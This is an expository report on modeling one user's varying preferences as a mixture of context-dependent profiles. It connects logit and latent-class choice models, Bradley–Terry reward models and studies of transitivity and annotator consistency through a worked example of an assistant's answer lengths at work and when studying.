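# Modeling a single user as a mixture of context-dependent preference profiles

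## How one person can have several preference profiles

A preference profile is a set of preferences that holds for one person in some contexts. Many people have more than one. Someone who wants terse answers from an AI assistant at work may want long explanations from the same assistant when studying in the evening, and neither wish is a mistake. This matters to anyone who tries to predict or serve a person's choices from a record of earlier ones, because such a record usually mixes several situations. (In voting theory the same phrase has another meaning, the list of all voters' rankings.)

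Researchers in two fields have built models for records of this kind. Economists and transport researchers study discrete choices, such as which car to buy or whether to take the bus or train. Researchers who train language models build reward models, which score an answer by how well it should satisfy a person. The two groups rarely cite each other, although their models start from nearly the same equation.

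### A user with two profiles

Suppose that one user asks an assistant for explanations in two contexts, at work and when studying. A context is the set of circumstances that can change what a person wants, such as task, audience, time or place. The assistant can give a terse, a medium or a long answer, and the user scores them like this:

| Context | Share of requests | Terse | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
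| Work | three quarters | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Studying | one quarter | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |

The request may read the same both times ("explain how this function works"), so its wording need not give the context away.

The numbers are hypothetical, but *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among people taking a test with an AI assistant. Novices under time pressure seemed to prefer concise answers, even less informative ones. When four of them later compared answers to their own queries without time pressure, they enjoyed the version with more context and explanation. This is weak evidence, since only four people made the comparison and each judged three or four queries.

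### From scores to choices

A score does not settle a choice. At work the user will now and then pick the medium answer over the terse one. Choice modelers allow for this with random utility: the utility of an option is its score plus a random error,

U(A) = V(A) + ε(A),

and the person picks the option with the highest utility. The score V is usually a weighted sum of the option's attributes, as in *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020). For a train journey the attributes might be price and travel time; for an answer, length and tone. The weights are the person's preferences in numerical form.

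The economist Daniel McFadden, a Nobel laureate in 2000, turned this idea into a working method. He recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on earlier work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. The key step, which the Nobel Prize (2018) website's background paper sets out, is an assumption about the errors. If they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities take the logit form:

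P(A) = exp(V(A)) / (sum of exp(V) over all options).

At work this gives the terse answer 81% of the choices, the medium one 18% and the long one about 1.5%. With only two options the rule reduces to a logistic function of the difference in scores,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B)))),

which makes that difference the log-odds of the choice. At work the user picks terse over long 98% of the time and terse over medium 82% of the time. When studying, the user picks terse over long only 2% of the time.

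The probabilities in this rule depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score in a row of the table would not change them. The data also don't determine the scale of the scores. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows that choices reveal only the product of the weights and a scale parameter, which shrinks as the errors spread out. Someone with strong preferences and erratic choices therefore looks the same as someone with mild preferences and steady choices. Modelers commonly set the scale to 1, as the table does.

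In McFadden's derivation, the error is random because the researcher draws a person from a population and cannot see that person's tastes, not because the person chooses at random. When a researcher applies the same formula to one person's repeated choices, the error includes any unrecorded differences between occasions, which may include the context.

### Bradley–Terry and reward models

Researchers who train language models call the two-option rule the Bradley–Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a form in which every item i has a positive strength p(i), and a judge prefers i to j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as exp(r), where r is the item's score, gives the logistic rule.

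To fit a reward model, developers collect prompts, each with two answers and a label showing which one a person chose. They add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs one number, the reward. For each pair, they subtract the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. They then adjust the model to minimize the average of −log σ(difference), where σ is the logistic function. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which seeks the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. A pair in which the chosen answer already leads by 4 points adds 0.02 to the total, while a pair in which it trails by 4 adds 4.02, so the choices that the model predicts poorly influence the fit most.

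*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only differences in that number matter, and comparisons are independent of one another and unaffected by who made them. Real preferences often break these assumptions. For a user with two profiles, the problem is that the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the person or the context. The prompt can carry some of the missing information, though. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, point out that preferences vary partly with the prompts people write, so a model trained on everyone's pooled choices can still learn that different questions call for different answers.

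The running example uses the scores both as log-odds in the choice rule and as the value of each answer to the user, so a long answer at work leaves the user 4 points worse off than a terse one. Treating the scores as value is an assumption that choices alone cannot confirm. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, which any order-preserving transformation of the true reward would do. McFadden (2013), in *The New Science of Pleasure*, traces a similar separation in economics, where utility began with Jeremy Bentham as felt pleasure and pain and by the mid-twentieth century had become an index of preference that economists inferred from demand. The example also assumes that a point at work is worth as much to the user as a point when studying. Without that assumption, nobody could weigh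 a loss in one context against a gain in the other.

### Variation between people and within one person

An occasion is one situation in which a person makes a choice or receives an answer. Models of repeated choice label each choice by the person n and the occasion t, and in *Functional effects models* (2025) each person also has their own weights. If the weights may differ by occasion as well, the utility of option j becomes

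U(j, n, t) = β(n, t) · x(j, n, t) + ε(j, n, t),

where x holds the option's attributes and β the weights. With one weight for each answer length, β for the example user is (4, 2.5, 0) on a work occasion and (0, 2.5, 4) on a study occasion.

Between-person variation is how much typical weights differ from one person to another, and within-person variation is how much one person's weights differ from one occasion to another. *Sparse Covariance Estimation in Logit Mixture Models* (2020) uses a separate covariance matrix for each. The first describes how personal averages vary across the population, and the second describes how the weights for single choices vary around a person's own average. Distinguishing the two kinds of variation requires several choices from each person.

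*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimated how much the weight people put on features of AI answers varies between people and between conversations of the same person. The data came from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In the sample, 1,396 people held about six conversations each and rated up to four models' answers to their own opening prompts. On average, people rated longer answers higher, with a weight of 0.23 (in standard deviations of a person's ratings per standard deviation of length). The standard deviation of that weight was 0.171 both between people and between conversations of the same person. The weight on lists and headings varied between people (0.076) and hardly at all within them (0.001), while the weight on relevance to the prompt varied within people (0.156) and hardly at all between them (0.002).

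Knowing who is asking therefore explains about half of the variation in length preference. But a complete reversal like the one in the running example would be unusual in these data. If the weights follow a normal curve, a person with the average weight would favor shorter answers in roughly one conversation in eleven. PRISM may understate how much a person's length preference varies, because the models were instructed to stay under 50 words, so participants were not choosing between very short and very long answers.

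### Error, context and lasting change

Within-person variation has three sources, and two of them can sit in the weights:

β(n, t) = b(n) + d(n, c) + h(n, t).

The term b(n) is the person's baseline, d(n, c) is the shift due to context c, and h(n, t) is lasting change since the baseline. Random error, the third source, is in ε, which is separate from the weights.

When the same person judges the same thing twice and gives different answers, the difference is random error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 44 such cases in PRISM. In each, one annotator gave the same model's identical response to an identical prompt two scores 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. The search kept only gaps of at least 15 points, so the cases show that large inconsistencies happen, but not how common they are.

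Context-dependent preferences are systematic, so a preference returns when its context does. Chen and colleagues found shifts of this kind that people shared. Responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on average. This difference grew by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and it was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. Individual examples are easy to find but harder to interpret. In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) describe an annotator who preferred a numbered, step-by-step answer about cooking lasagne but flowing prose about last-minute cramming. They call this a contextual preference shift, and it may well be one, but with only one choice on each topic, it could also be error.

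A lasting change in preference persists when the old situation returns. A user whose assistant once sent a message too early may insist on confirming every message from then on. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, separate such changes from the effects of context by labelling each preference with its user, context, attribute and time. Their benchmark for assistants' memory has four simulated users with 14 attributes each. Of the 56 user–attribute pairs, 18 have different settings at work and in personal life, and each user goes through five events that each permanently change one setting. The researchers based these users on television characters and filled some gaps themselves, so 18 in 56 is a design choice, not an estimate of how real people differ. Studying lasting change in real people requires answers from the same person at two dates. The original PRISM study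 asked for each person's priorities only once, but Kirk and colleagues went back to 530 of its participants two years later and linked their new answers to the old ones.

Context dependence can be confused with error or lasting change. If we delete the context from the example user's log, the user picks terse answers over long ones in about 74% of all comparisons. A person with one stable profile, in which terse leads long by 1.05 points, would produce the same percentage, so the choices made in study sessions would look like errors. If the log instead covered a month of exam preparation followed by a month at the office, the user would seem to have permanently lost the preference for long answers, until the next exam brought it back.

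A user's choices can seem inconsistent because of error, a lasting change in preferences, or context dependence, and the correct response differs for each. Error averages out with more data, whereas a lasting change makes older data misleading. When preferences depend on context, old choices remain valid for the contexts in which they were made, and averaging them together hides the differences between contexts.

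### Four ways to treat the variation

One view is that a person has a single stable profile and any variation around it is noise. A model based on this view gives each answer one score for that user and treats departures from it as error. The example user would have one ranking with terse answers at the top, and choosing a long answer during a study session would count as a deviation. Someone who holds this view can accept that situations affect people and still claim that a single profile predicts and serves them well enough, given the data anyone is likely to have.

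Another possibility is that the person switches between a few discrete profiles. The example user has two, and the assistant has to work out which one applies. Economists represent this with latent-class models, in which each person or occasion belongs to an unobserved class with its own preferences. The counterpart in reward modeling is the mixture of experts, which combines several sub-models using weights computed from the input.

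Preferences can also vary continuously, without a fixed set of profiles. The weights then change smoothly with context, such as time pressure, audience or familiarity with the subject, and work and study are two points among many. A user reading up on a topic an hour before a meeting might be halfway between them. The scores would then be 2, 2.5 and 2, so the medium answer would score highest, although it wins in neither row of the table. In choice modeling, the mixed logit treats the weights as following a probability distribution, and *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) extends it to account for the choice situation.

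The remaining position treats variation as a reason to ask. If the record does not settle which preference applies, the assistant can ask the user ("short answer or full explanation?") or confirm that a remembered preference still holds. This is compatible with any of the other three accounts of the person, since an assistant needs some idea of the possible answers before it can ask a useful question. It differs from them on who should resolve the uncertainty. Questions take the user's time, however, and an assistant that asked one before every explanation would soon exhaust the user's patience.

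## The view that one stable preference plus noise is enough

The simplest explanation for a user's varying choices is that the user has one profile and sometimes fails to act on it. People do contradict themselves when nothing relevant has changed. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives the example of two gold coins that weigh 100 and 105 grams. Everybody wants the heavier coin, but someone who may lift each coin only once has about a 20% chance of judging the lighter one heavier. This mistake is not evidence of a second profile that favors less gold. Choosing between two AI answers leaves more room for error, since the user has to read both, remember one while reading the other, and compare them.

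Someone who seems to have several preference profiles may just make noisier choices than average. Birnbaum describes 327 people who each made the same ten choices between gambles twice. Of these, 183 reversed at most one choice, and 141 of the 183 shared a single ranking of the gambles. Estimated error rates among the 183 ranged from 0 to 4%, depending on the choice, compared with 9 to 32% among the other 144 people. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the moral choices of all 28 participants were also compatible with one transitive preference plus noise.

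A single profile also needs less data. The assistant has to estimate each additional profile from its own share of the user's choices, and may then misjudge which profile applies. With a few dozen choices on record, one slightly inaccurate profile may serve the user better than two poorly estimated ones. Economists can often accept a slightly inaccurate model too. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) remark in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* that inconsistent choices pose little problem for economic models if the inconsistency comes only from noisy decision making.

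The problem with this view is that enough noise can explain almost any record. In the study of moral judgment, the single-preference model performed poorly once the researchers put tighter limits on the error rate. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) accept the noise account for people who choose very consistently. But participants in experiments often pick one option over another close to half the time, and Regenwetter and his colleagues find a theory that allows error rates near 50% unsatisfying.

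### The dispute over cycles

A single profile makes one testable prediction. If a user picks terse over medium answers more than half the time, and medium over long ones more than half the time, they should also pick terse over long more than half the time. Choice researchers call this weak stochastic transitivity. Errors shrink these majorities but cannot reverse them if each error rate is below one half. One stable ranking plus ordinary error therefore cannot explain a user whose majority choices form a cycle.

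Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce such circles. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers. He expected people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighboring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the two extremes and take the better odds. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, he kept the eight whose choices leaned this way. Each then judged all ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student took the larger prize in 75 to 85% of choices between neighbors, yet picked the gamble with the largest prize over the one with the best odds only 15% of the time. By Tversky's tests, five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity.

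Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a cycle of majority choices does not prove that a person's preferences are intransitive. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and chooses between two of three places each time. She picks the alumni center over the library in 20 of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 of 30. She always picks the place nearest the room where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her ranking is therefore transitive on any given day, although her choices look irrational when pooled. In this report's terms, she has three profiles, and the day of the week is the context.

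Their mixture model generalizes the story. A person is in some mental state at each choice, every state has its own transitive ranking, and the probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of the states that rank x above y. This permits circles of majorities but not every set of percentages. For any three options,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

A professor who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time, even if her ranking changes from one choice to the next. Six of Tversky's eight students broke some inequality of this kind, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated prizes and two additional sets of gambles. Each student judged every pair 20 times. Only one of the 18 broke the inequalities significantly,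 in two of the three sets.

These results support transitivity but don't settle whether people have one ranking or several. Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for circular preferences is weak, but he reads the most common pattern in the new data as a single transitive order with errors. Neither test would detect that the example user has two rankings, even though they are exact opposites. Over all requests, that user picks terse over medium 63% of the time, medium over long 74% and terse over long 74%, so the majorities form no circle and the percentages satisfy the inequality.

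### Clumping within sessions

Percentages hide the two profiles because they don't record which choices occurred together. Birnbaum illustrates this with two imaginary people who make three choices in each of 100 rounds and have almost identical overall percentages. One moves between three transitive rankings. The other chooses in a circle in every round (A over B, B over C, and C over A, or the reverse), about two thirds of the time in one direction and one third in the other.

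Choices that share a situation can separate noise from switching. Suppose that the example user compares a terse and a long answer twice in the same session, with other tasks in between. Overall the user picks terse with probability 0.741. If one profile with independent noise produces the choices, the probability of picking terse both times is 0.741², or 0.549. If the user has two profiles and the session has one context, it is

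0.75 × 0.982² + 0.25 × 0.018² = 0.723.

The full comparison looks like this:

| Two choices in one session | One profile, independent noise | Two profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Both terse | 54.9% | 72.3% |
| One terse, one long | 38.4% | 3.5% |
| Both long | 6.7% | 24.1% |

With two profiles, almost all of the user's contradictions fall between sessions rather than within them. Even a small sample can show the difference from one noisy profile. Over ten such sessions, one noisy profile would produce at least one contradiction within a session more than 99% of the time, whereas two profiles would do so only about 30% of the time.

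Birnbaum's true-and-error model turns the comparison into estimates. Let p be the share of sessions in which the user truly prefers terse answers, and e the chance that a single choice goes against the true preference of that session. Then

P(both terse) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e).

The lower equation contains only e, so the rate of contradictions within sessions determines the error rate. For the example user, a contradiction rate of 3.5% gives an error rate of 1.8%. The overall preference for terse answers then gives p = 0.75, the share of requests that come from work. The one-profile view is the special case in which p is 0 or 1. Two choices in a session are then independent, and the clumping disappears.

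Each person's answers have to be tested separately. When Birnbaum pooled the answers of the 327 gamblers, independence failed badly for all ten choices, while the true-and-error model fitted all ten. But pooled answers will also violate independence when each person has one stable profile, because cautious people choose the safe gamble both times and bold people choose the risky one. Memory is another possible cause, because a user who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent. Experimenters put filler questions between repetitions to prevent this.

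### Evidence from repeated choices by one person

Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test assumes that one person's choices are independent, so Birnbaum checked their data for dependence. For 15 of the 18 students, two rounds of choices were less alike the further apart they were in time. In a follow-up paper, *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, Birnbaum (2012) shuffled each student's answers 100,000 times to estimate how much apparent dependence chance would produce. Eight of the 18 students' choices departed significantly from independence on at least one of two measures.

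In *Birnbaum's (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates* (2013), Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, defended the original analysis. They argued that independence is an assumption of the statistical test, not of the mixture model. They also applied an older test, which counts how often a person changes their answer from one presentation of a gamble pair to the next. It rejected independence in about 3% of 540 cases, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Birnbaum had used only one of the three sets of gambles, and his findings did not replicate for the same students on the other two.

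The failure on the other two sets is a serious objection. The 3% figure is less informative, because the older test covers only one pair of options at a time. If an assistant asked the example user to choose between terse and long once per session, and work and study sessions came in random order, the choices would look like tosses of a coin that lands on terse 74% of the time. The test would not detect that the user has two opposite profiles.

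A later experiment suits the question better. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) had students make each choice twice in each of 30 short sessions, with the trials shuffled and the options' positions swapped. Two students answered more or less at random. Among the other 22, the median rate of agreement between a student's two answers within a session was 90%. Fourteen of the 22 showed evidence that their true preferences changed during the study, and 21 contradicted themselves more often the further apart two sessions were. Six had essentially one true pattern of preferences throughout.

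A constant preference with independent errors is therefore the wrong model for most of these students, but the results do not support profiles tied to situations either. The students finished all 30 sessions within two hours, with no change of task or audience that could have prompted a different profile. One student shifted to a new pattern after 21 sessions and kept it almost perfectly to the end, which looks more like a lasting change than a switch between profiles. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) model this kind of behavior as a gradual drift in the quantities that govern a person's choices, such as the weight on a large prize, which implies neither one fixed profile nor a set of profiles to return to.

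### Preferences constructed at the moment of choice

A more radical objection is that there may be no stored preference at all, neither one nor several. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* applies this argument from psychology to the training of language models. It draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than consulting a complete stored ranking. This would explain why people who choose A over B may still give B the higher score on a numerical scale, and why a treatment with a 90% survival rate attracts different choices from one with a 10% mortality rate. Some answers may reflect no preference at all. In political surveys that the paper cites, people who answered the same question months apart gave nearly random answers on several issues.

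Annotators, the people who judge answers for training data, may not notice how loosely they hold a preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not detect when researchers had swapped their preferences, which psychologists call choice blindness. Reward models trained on unstable labels showed no change on the standard evaluation metrics, so a good score does not prove that the labels recorded stable preferences. The choice of annotators can also affect the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful.

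Profiles can be useful even if users construct their preferences and have no stored profiles to recover. A user who has never thought about answer length may still form a preference for short answers whenever a deadline is near, and a profile can describe that pattern even if nothing in the user's head corresponds to it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* itself allows that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model may reasonably learn. On this argument, the model should not learn variation that depends on the wording of a question or the order of the options.

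The set of options on offer belongs in the same category as wording and order. Decision researchers often call its influence a context effect, but it differs from the influence of a situation. At work, the example user picks terse over medium answers by about 4.5 to 1. Under the logit rule, adding a long answer to the menu leaves that ratio unchanged. If the long answer makes the medium one look like a sensible compromise and the ratio falls to 2 to 1, the user's situation is still the same, so switching from the work profile to the study profile would be wrong. The right response is to model how options affect each other or to show a different menu.

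Such effects can even produce circular choices. Suppose gamble X pays 15, 15 or 3 with equal probability, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5 with equal probability. X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, even if their mood and situation stay the same. No single score per gamble can reproduce those choices. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries on this principle and found that circular choices could be the most common pattern. Choices also changed systematically when they added or removed options.

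In preference data for language models, the answers a user chooses between can vary with the situation. If an assistant tends to draft shorter answers for work than for study, the user will compare terse answers with medium ones at work and medium answers with long ones while studying. The user's choices may then differ between work and study even though their preferences don't. To separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the answers offered, a researcher has to offer the same answers in both situations.

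### How often people repeat a judgment of AI answers

The most direct way to measure how much of the variation in real judgments is noise is to give the same person the same comparison again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with people who judged answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, only one answer drew on stored memories of the person. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

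On the one-profile view, 68% agreement implies that participants judged against their own preferences one time in five, assuming that those preferences did not change in three days and that every judgment had the same chance of error. A perfect model of their preferences would then match a single judgment only 80% of the time. A developer whose reward model stops at 75% might suspect hidden profiles when much of the shortfall from 100% is error. The sample is small, though, and chance alone could have produced a figure anywhere from about 57% to 79%, even without allowing for the fact that each person contributed several comparisons.

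Switching between profiles could also produce the same 68%. If the example user compared terse and long answers on two days, with the context drawn afresh each time, the two choices would agree 62% of the time, compared with 96% within a session. Repeating comparisons after three days cannot distinguish a noisy user from one who was at work on Monday and studying on Thursday, unless somebody records the context or repeats some comparisons on the same day.

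Carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators how similar two AI answers were and later showed them some pairs again in reversed order. The researchers report that each annotator's ratings were highly stable, even though different annotators agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning. When the two answers were identical, 46 of 48 ratings were the highest possible. People can evidently judge AI answers with care, but similarity is closer to a question of fact than preference is, so these results do not show how stable the same people's preferences would be.

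Chen and colleagues found that the weight a person gives to length varies from one conversation to another. This result comes closer to the clumping test, because each conversation supplied several ratings. It is evidence against a strictly constant weight, but it does not show that the person has separate profiles. Each conversation had its own opening prompt, so a person with one stable rule, such as "long answers for complicated questions", would produce the same variation.

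### What a defender of profiles must show

To establish that a user has several preference profiles, a study must show that the user's choices cluster by situation and that the same preferences return when the situation does. Inconsistent choices alone may reflect noise, and drift or memory can also make similar choices cluster in time. A suitable experiment would ask the user to choose between the same two answers, in the same words, during work and study sessions that alternate over several weeks, and would repeat the comparison within each session.

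For the example user, choices from two work sessions would agree 96% of the time, whether the sessions were a day or a month apart, while choices from a work session and a study session would agree only 4% of the time. A single noisy profile would give 62% agreement in both cases. With drift, agreement would fall as the interval grew, regardless of context. Birnbaum repeated choices within sessions but did not change the situation, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated its comparisons across days but did not test the effect of context. A defender of profiles would also have to show that profiles predict new choices well enough to justify the extra data they need.

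## The case for discrete profiles: latent classes and mixtures of reward models

People often describe what they want by role, expecting one kind of explanation from a colleague and another from a tutor. Discrete profiles divide preferences in the same way, and the user might recognize and name each one.

Discrete profiles are easy to read, and a reader who doubts them can see which number to dispute. Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2007), in *A systematic comparison of continuous and discrete mixture models*, analyzed how 1,723 Danish car travelers chose between a cheaper, slower trip and a faster, more expensive one. For shopping trips, their two-class model put the value of an hour's travel time at about 103 kroner for 21% of travelers and 14 kroner for the rest, so the average of 33 kroner describes neither group.

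After a penalty for the number of parameters, the two-class model also fitted slightly better than a mixed logit for all six trip purposes. It took one or two seconds to estimate, against 51 to 131 seconds for the mixed logit. Computers are much faster now, but a mixed logit still needs more computation because it has to approximate an integral by simulation, while a latent-class model adds up a few terms.

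A user can also correct the assistant without knowing any statistics. If the assistant has picked the wrong profile, the user can say "I'm studying now" to change length, tone and pace together. If the profile itself is wrong, the user can edit it.

Profiles reduce the data needed because contexts share them. Suppose an assistant distinguishes 20 contexts and ten attributes of answers. Learning separate weights for every context requires 200 numbers. Two profiles require only 40, made up of 20 weights and one probability for each context. A single choice also improves predictions about options the user has not compared yet. At the start of a session, the model's predicted probability that the example user will pick a medium answer over a terse one is 37%. Once the user has picked long over terse, that probability rises to 89% for the rest of the session.

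All of this assumes that a user's preferences about different attributes change together. If length and tone varied independently, so that some study sessions called for long, brisk answers and others for short, gentle ones, two profiles would not be enough. Four attributes that each switch independently between two settings would need 16 profiles, and most of the savings would disappear.

### One class per person or one class per occasion

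In a latent-class logit, choices within class k follow the logit rule with that class's weights, β(k), which gives option j a probability P(j | k). Each class also has a probability π(k), and these probabilities add up to 1. The example user has two classes, work with probability 0.75 and study with probability 0.25.

When the record contains several choices, the modeler has to decide how often the model draws a class. Choice modelers usually have it draw one per person. In the version that Wu and Daziano (2023), in *On Assignment to Classes in Latent Class Logit Models*, set out, a consumer belongs to the same class on every occasion. The probability of a person's whole record is then a sum over classes of a product over occasions:

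L = Σ over k of [ π(k) × Π over t of P(y(t) | k) ],

where y(t) is the choice on occasion t. If the model draws a new class on every occasion, the probability is a product over occasions of a sum over classes:

L = Π over t of [ Σ over k of π(k) × P(y(t) | k) ].

The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the product, but they make different assumptions about people. With one class per person, people differ from one another but each is consistent. If the class is instead drawn anew on each occasion, anyone may switch at any time, and people do not differ from one another unless the modeler gives each person their own probabilities or weights. A latent-class study can therefore find strong evidence for several classes without showing that anyone has more than one profile. The Danish result is an example, because Hess and colleagues held each traveler's class fixed across all of that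 traveler's choices.

Between these two forms lies a model that draws one class per session. The product over choices then sits inside the sum for each session, and the sessions multiply together. Suppose that the example user compares terse and long answers twice on Monday, choosing terse both times, and twice on Thursday, choosing long both times. The three forms give this record very different probabilities:

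| When the model draws a class | Probability of the record |
|---|---|
| Once for the person | 0.03% |
| Once for each session | 17.5% |
| Once for each choice | 3.7% |

If the person belongs to one class, two of the four choices have to be errors. Drawing a new class for each choice makes the grouping by day a coincidence, and a single noisy profile would also give exactly 3.7%. As long as the two options stay the same and the class probabilities are constant, drawing a class for every choice adds nothing to the one-profile view.

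The session form requires someone to mark where each session ends, whereas a hidden Markov model infers the breaks. It assumes that the current class depends on the previous one, with some probability of switching at each step. Suppose the example user has a 10% chance of moving from work to study between requests and a 30% chance of moving back, which keeps the overall share of work at 75%. After the user picks long over terse, the probability that the next request comes from work is 33%. It would be 5% if the class could never change, and 75% if the model drew a new class each time. Both are extreme cases of the hidden Markov model, and the persistence of the profiles can be estimated from the data.

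### Estimating classes that nobody observed

If the log recorded the active class, a modeler could fit a separate logit to each class's choices. Without that record, modelers usually use expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating the classes and fitting the profiles.

The expectation step uses the current estimates to calculate how probable each class is, given what the user chose. Suppose that the example user picks long over terse. By Bayes' rule,

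P(work | long) = (0.75 × 0.018) / (0.75 × 0.018 + 0.25 × 0.982) ≈ 0.05.

One choice has cut the probability of the work profile from 0.75 to about 0.05. The maximization step uses these probabilities as weights, so this choice counts about 5% toward the new estimate of the work profile and about 95% toward that of the study profile. The new share of each class is its average probability over all sessions. The two steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising. *Latent class choice model with a flexible class membership component* derives a similar procedure for choices of travel mode, using a clustering model instead of the usual formula for class membership.

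The procedure may stop at a local optimum, so Hess and colleagues advise running it from several starting points. It also doesn't name the classes, so someone has to judge from the weights that one class is "work", and that label may be wrong.

An update as large as the one above is safe only if the true error rate is as low as the model's assumed 1.8%. If the rate were one in five, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies if each user has a single profile, one choice of a long answer would lower the probability of the work profile only to 0.43.

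Wu and Daziano measured how many choices it takes to place a person in a class. They simulated 1,000 people whose weight on one attribute was −2, 0 or 2, depending on their class, and assigned each person to the most probable class. With one choice per person, the average error in the weight was 1.51. Guessing 0 for everybody would have given a smaller error of 1.0. The error fell to 0.35 with five choices, 0.13 with ten and 0.03 with fifty.

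Ten choices are not many, but in this simulation all of a person's choices came from the same class. If the class can change from session to session, only the current session's choices help identify it, and few users make ten comparisons before they want an answer. Part of the error with one choice came from poor estimates of the classes themselves, which would matter less for an assistant with a long history. Even so, a model of one person's profiles needs evidence from the context, as well as choices, to tell which profile is active.

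### Why this is also a mixture of experts

So far the probability of work has been 75% at every hour of the day. A latent-class model can make it depend on context through another logit formula,

π(k | c) = exp(γ(k) · c) / (sum of exp(γ · c) over all classes),

where c describes the context and γ(k) holds the coefficients for class k. Suppose that 90% of the example user's work requests arrive before six in the evening, but only 20% of the study requests. The probability of work is then 93% before six and 27% afterwards. If the user picks long over terse at eight o'clock, it falls below 1%.

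The probability of a choice in context c is

P(choice | c) = Σ over k of π(k | c) × P(choice | k).

In machine learning this is a mixture of experts. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues introduced the design in 1991, with small networks as the experts and a gating network that computes their weights. In 1994 Jordan and Jacobs fitted a hierarchical version by expectation–maximization, the method that choice modelers use for latent classes. The vocabularies correspond term by term:

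| Choice modeling | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Latent class | Expert, or reward head |
| Class membership model | Router, or gating network |
| Class probability before the choice | Router weight |
| Class probability after the choice | Responsibility |

The equivalence holds when the router mixes the experts' choice probabilities, as it does here. Some systems mix the experts' scores instead, which gives different predictions.

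A router's inputs determine what kind of variation it can describe. Wu and Daziano's class membership model is a router, but its only inputs are the consumer's socio-demographic characteristics, which do not change between morning and night. With the hour, the task or the audience as inputs, the same formula can describe how one person's preferences change.

The context may be uncertain. In *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025), a simulated agent has one profile for volatile conditions, which favors looking for hints, and another for stable conditions, which favors acting on what it already knows. The agent mixes them in proportion to its belief about the conditions, so it can act before it is certain. The simulation demonstrates a mechanism and is not evidence about people.

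In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) select whichever of several reward models is most likely to identify the better answer in each comparison. Their system assumes that there is one correct label and that different models are good at finding it on different topics. It therefore does not model the preferences of a user with two profiles, who has a correct label for each profile.

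### Brand preferences that change with the occasion

Consumer research offers more direct evidence that one person's preferences change with the situation. In *Modeling Variation in Brand Preference*, Yang, Allenby and Fennel (2002) surveyed 842 beer drinkers in six regional markets about the brands they preferred in different settings. To illustrate, they describe a person who chooses Schaefer when drinking alone, Budweiser for a party, Corona on the beach and Heineken when dining out. Both the person and the setting had large effects on preferences.

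The researchers also asked about motives, such as thirst or the wish to display refined taste. Motives explained more of the variation in preference than a simple interaction between person and setting did. People in the same setting often had different motives, and one person's motives could change with the setting. Yang and colleagues conclude that marketers should analyze a person doing an activity on a particular occasion, not the person alone. They accept that people can summarize their preferences across occasions for activities that nearly always happen in the same surroundings, such as doing laundry.

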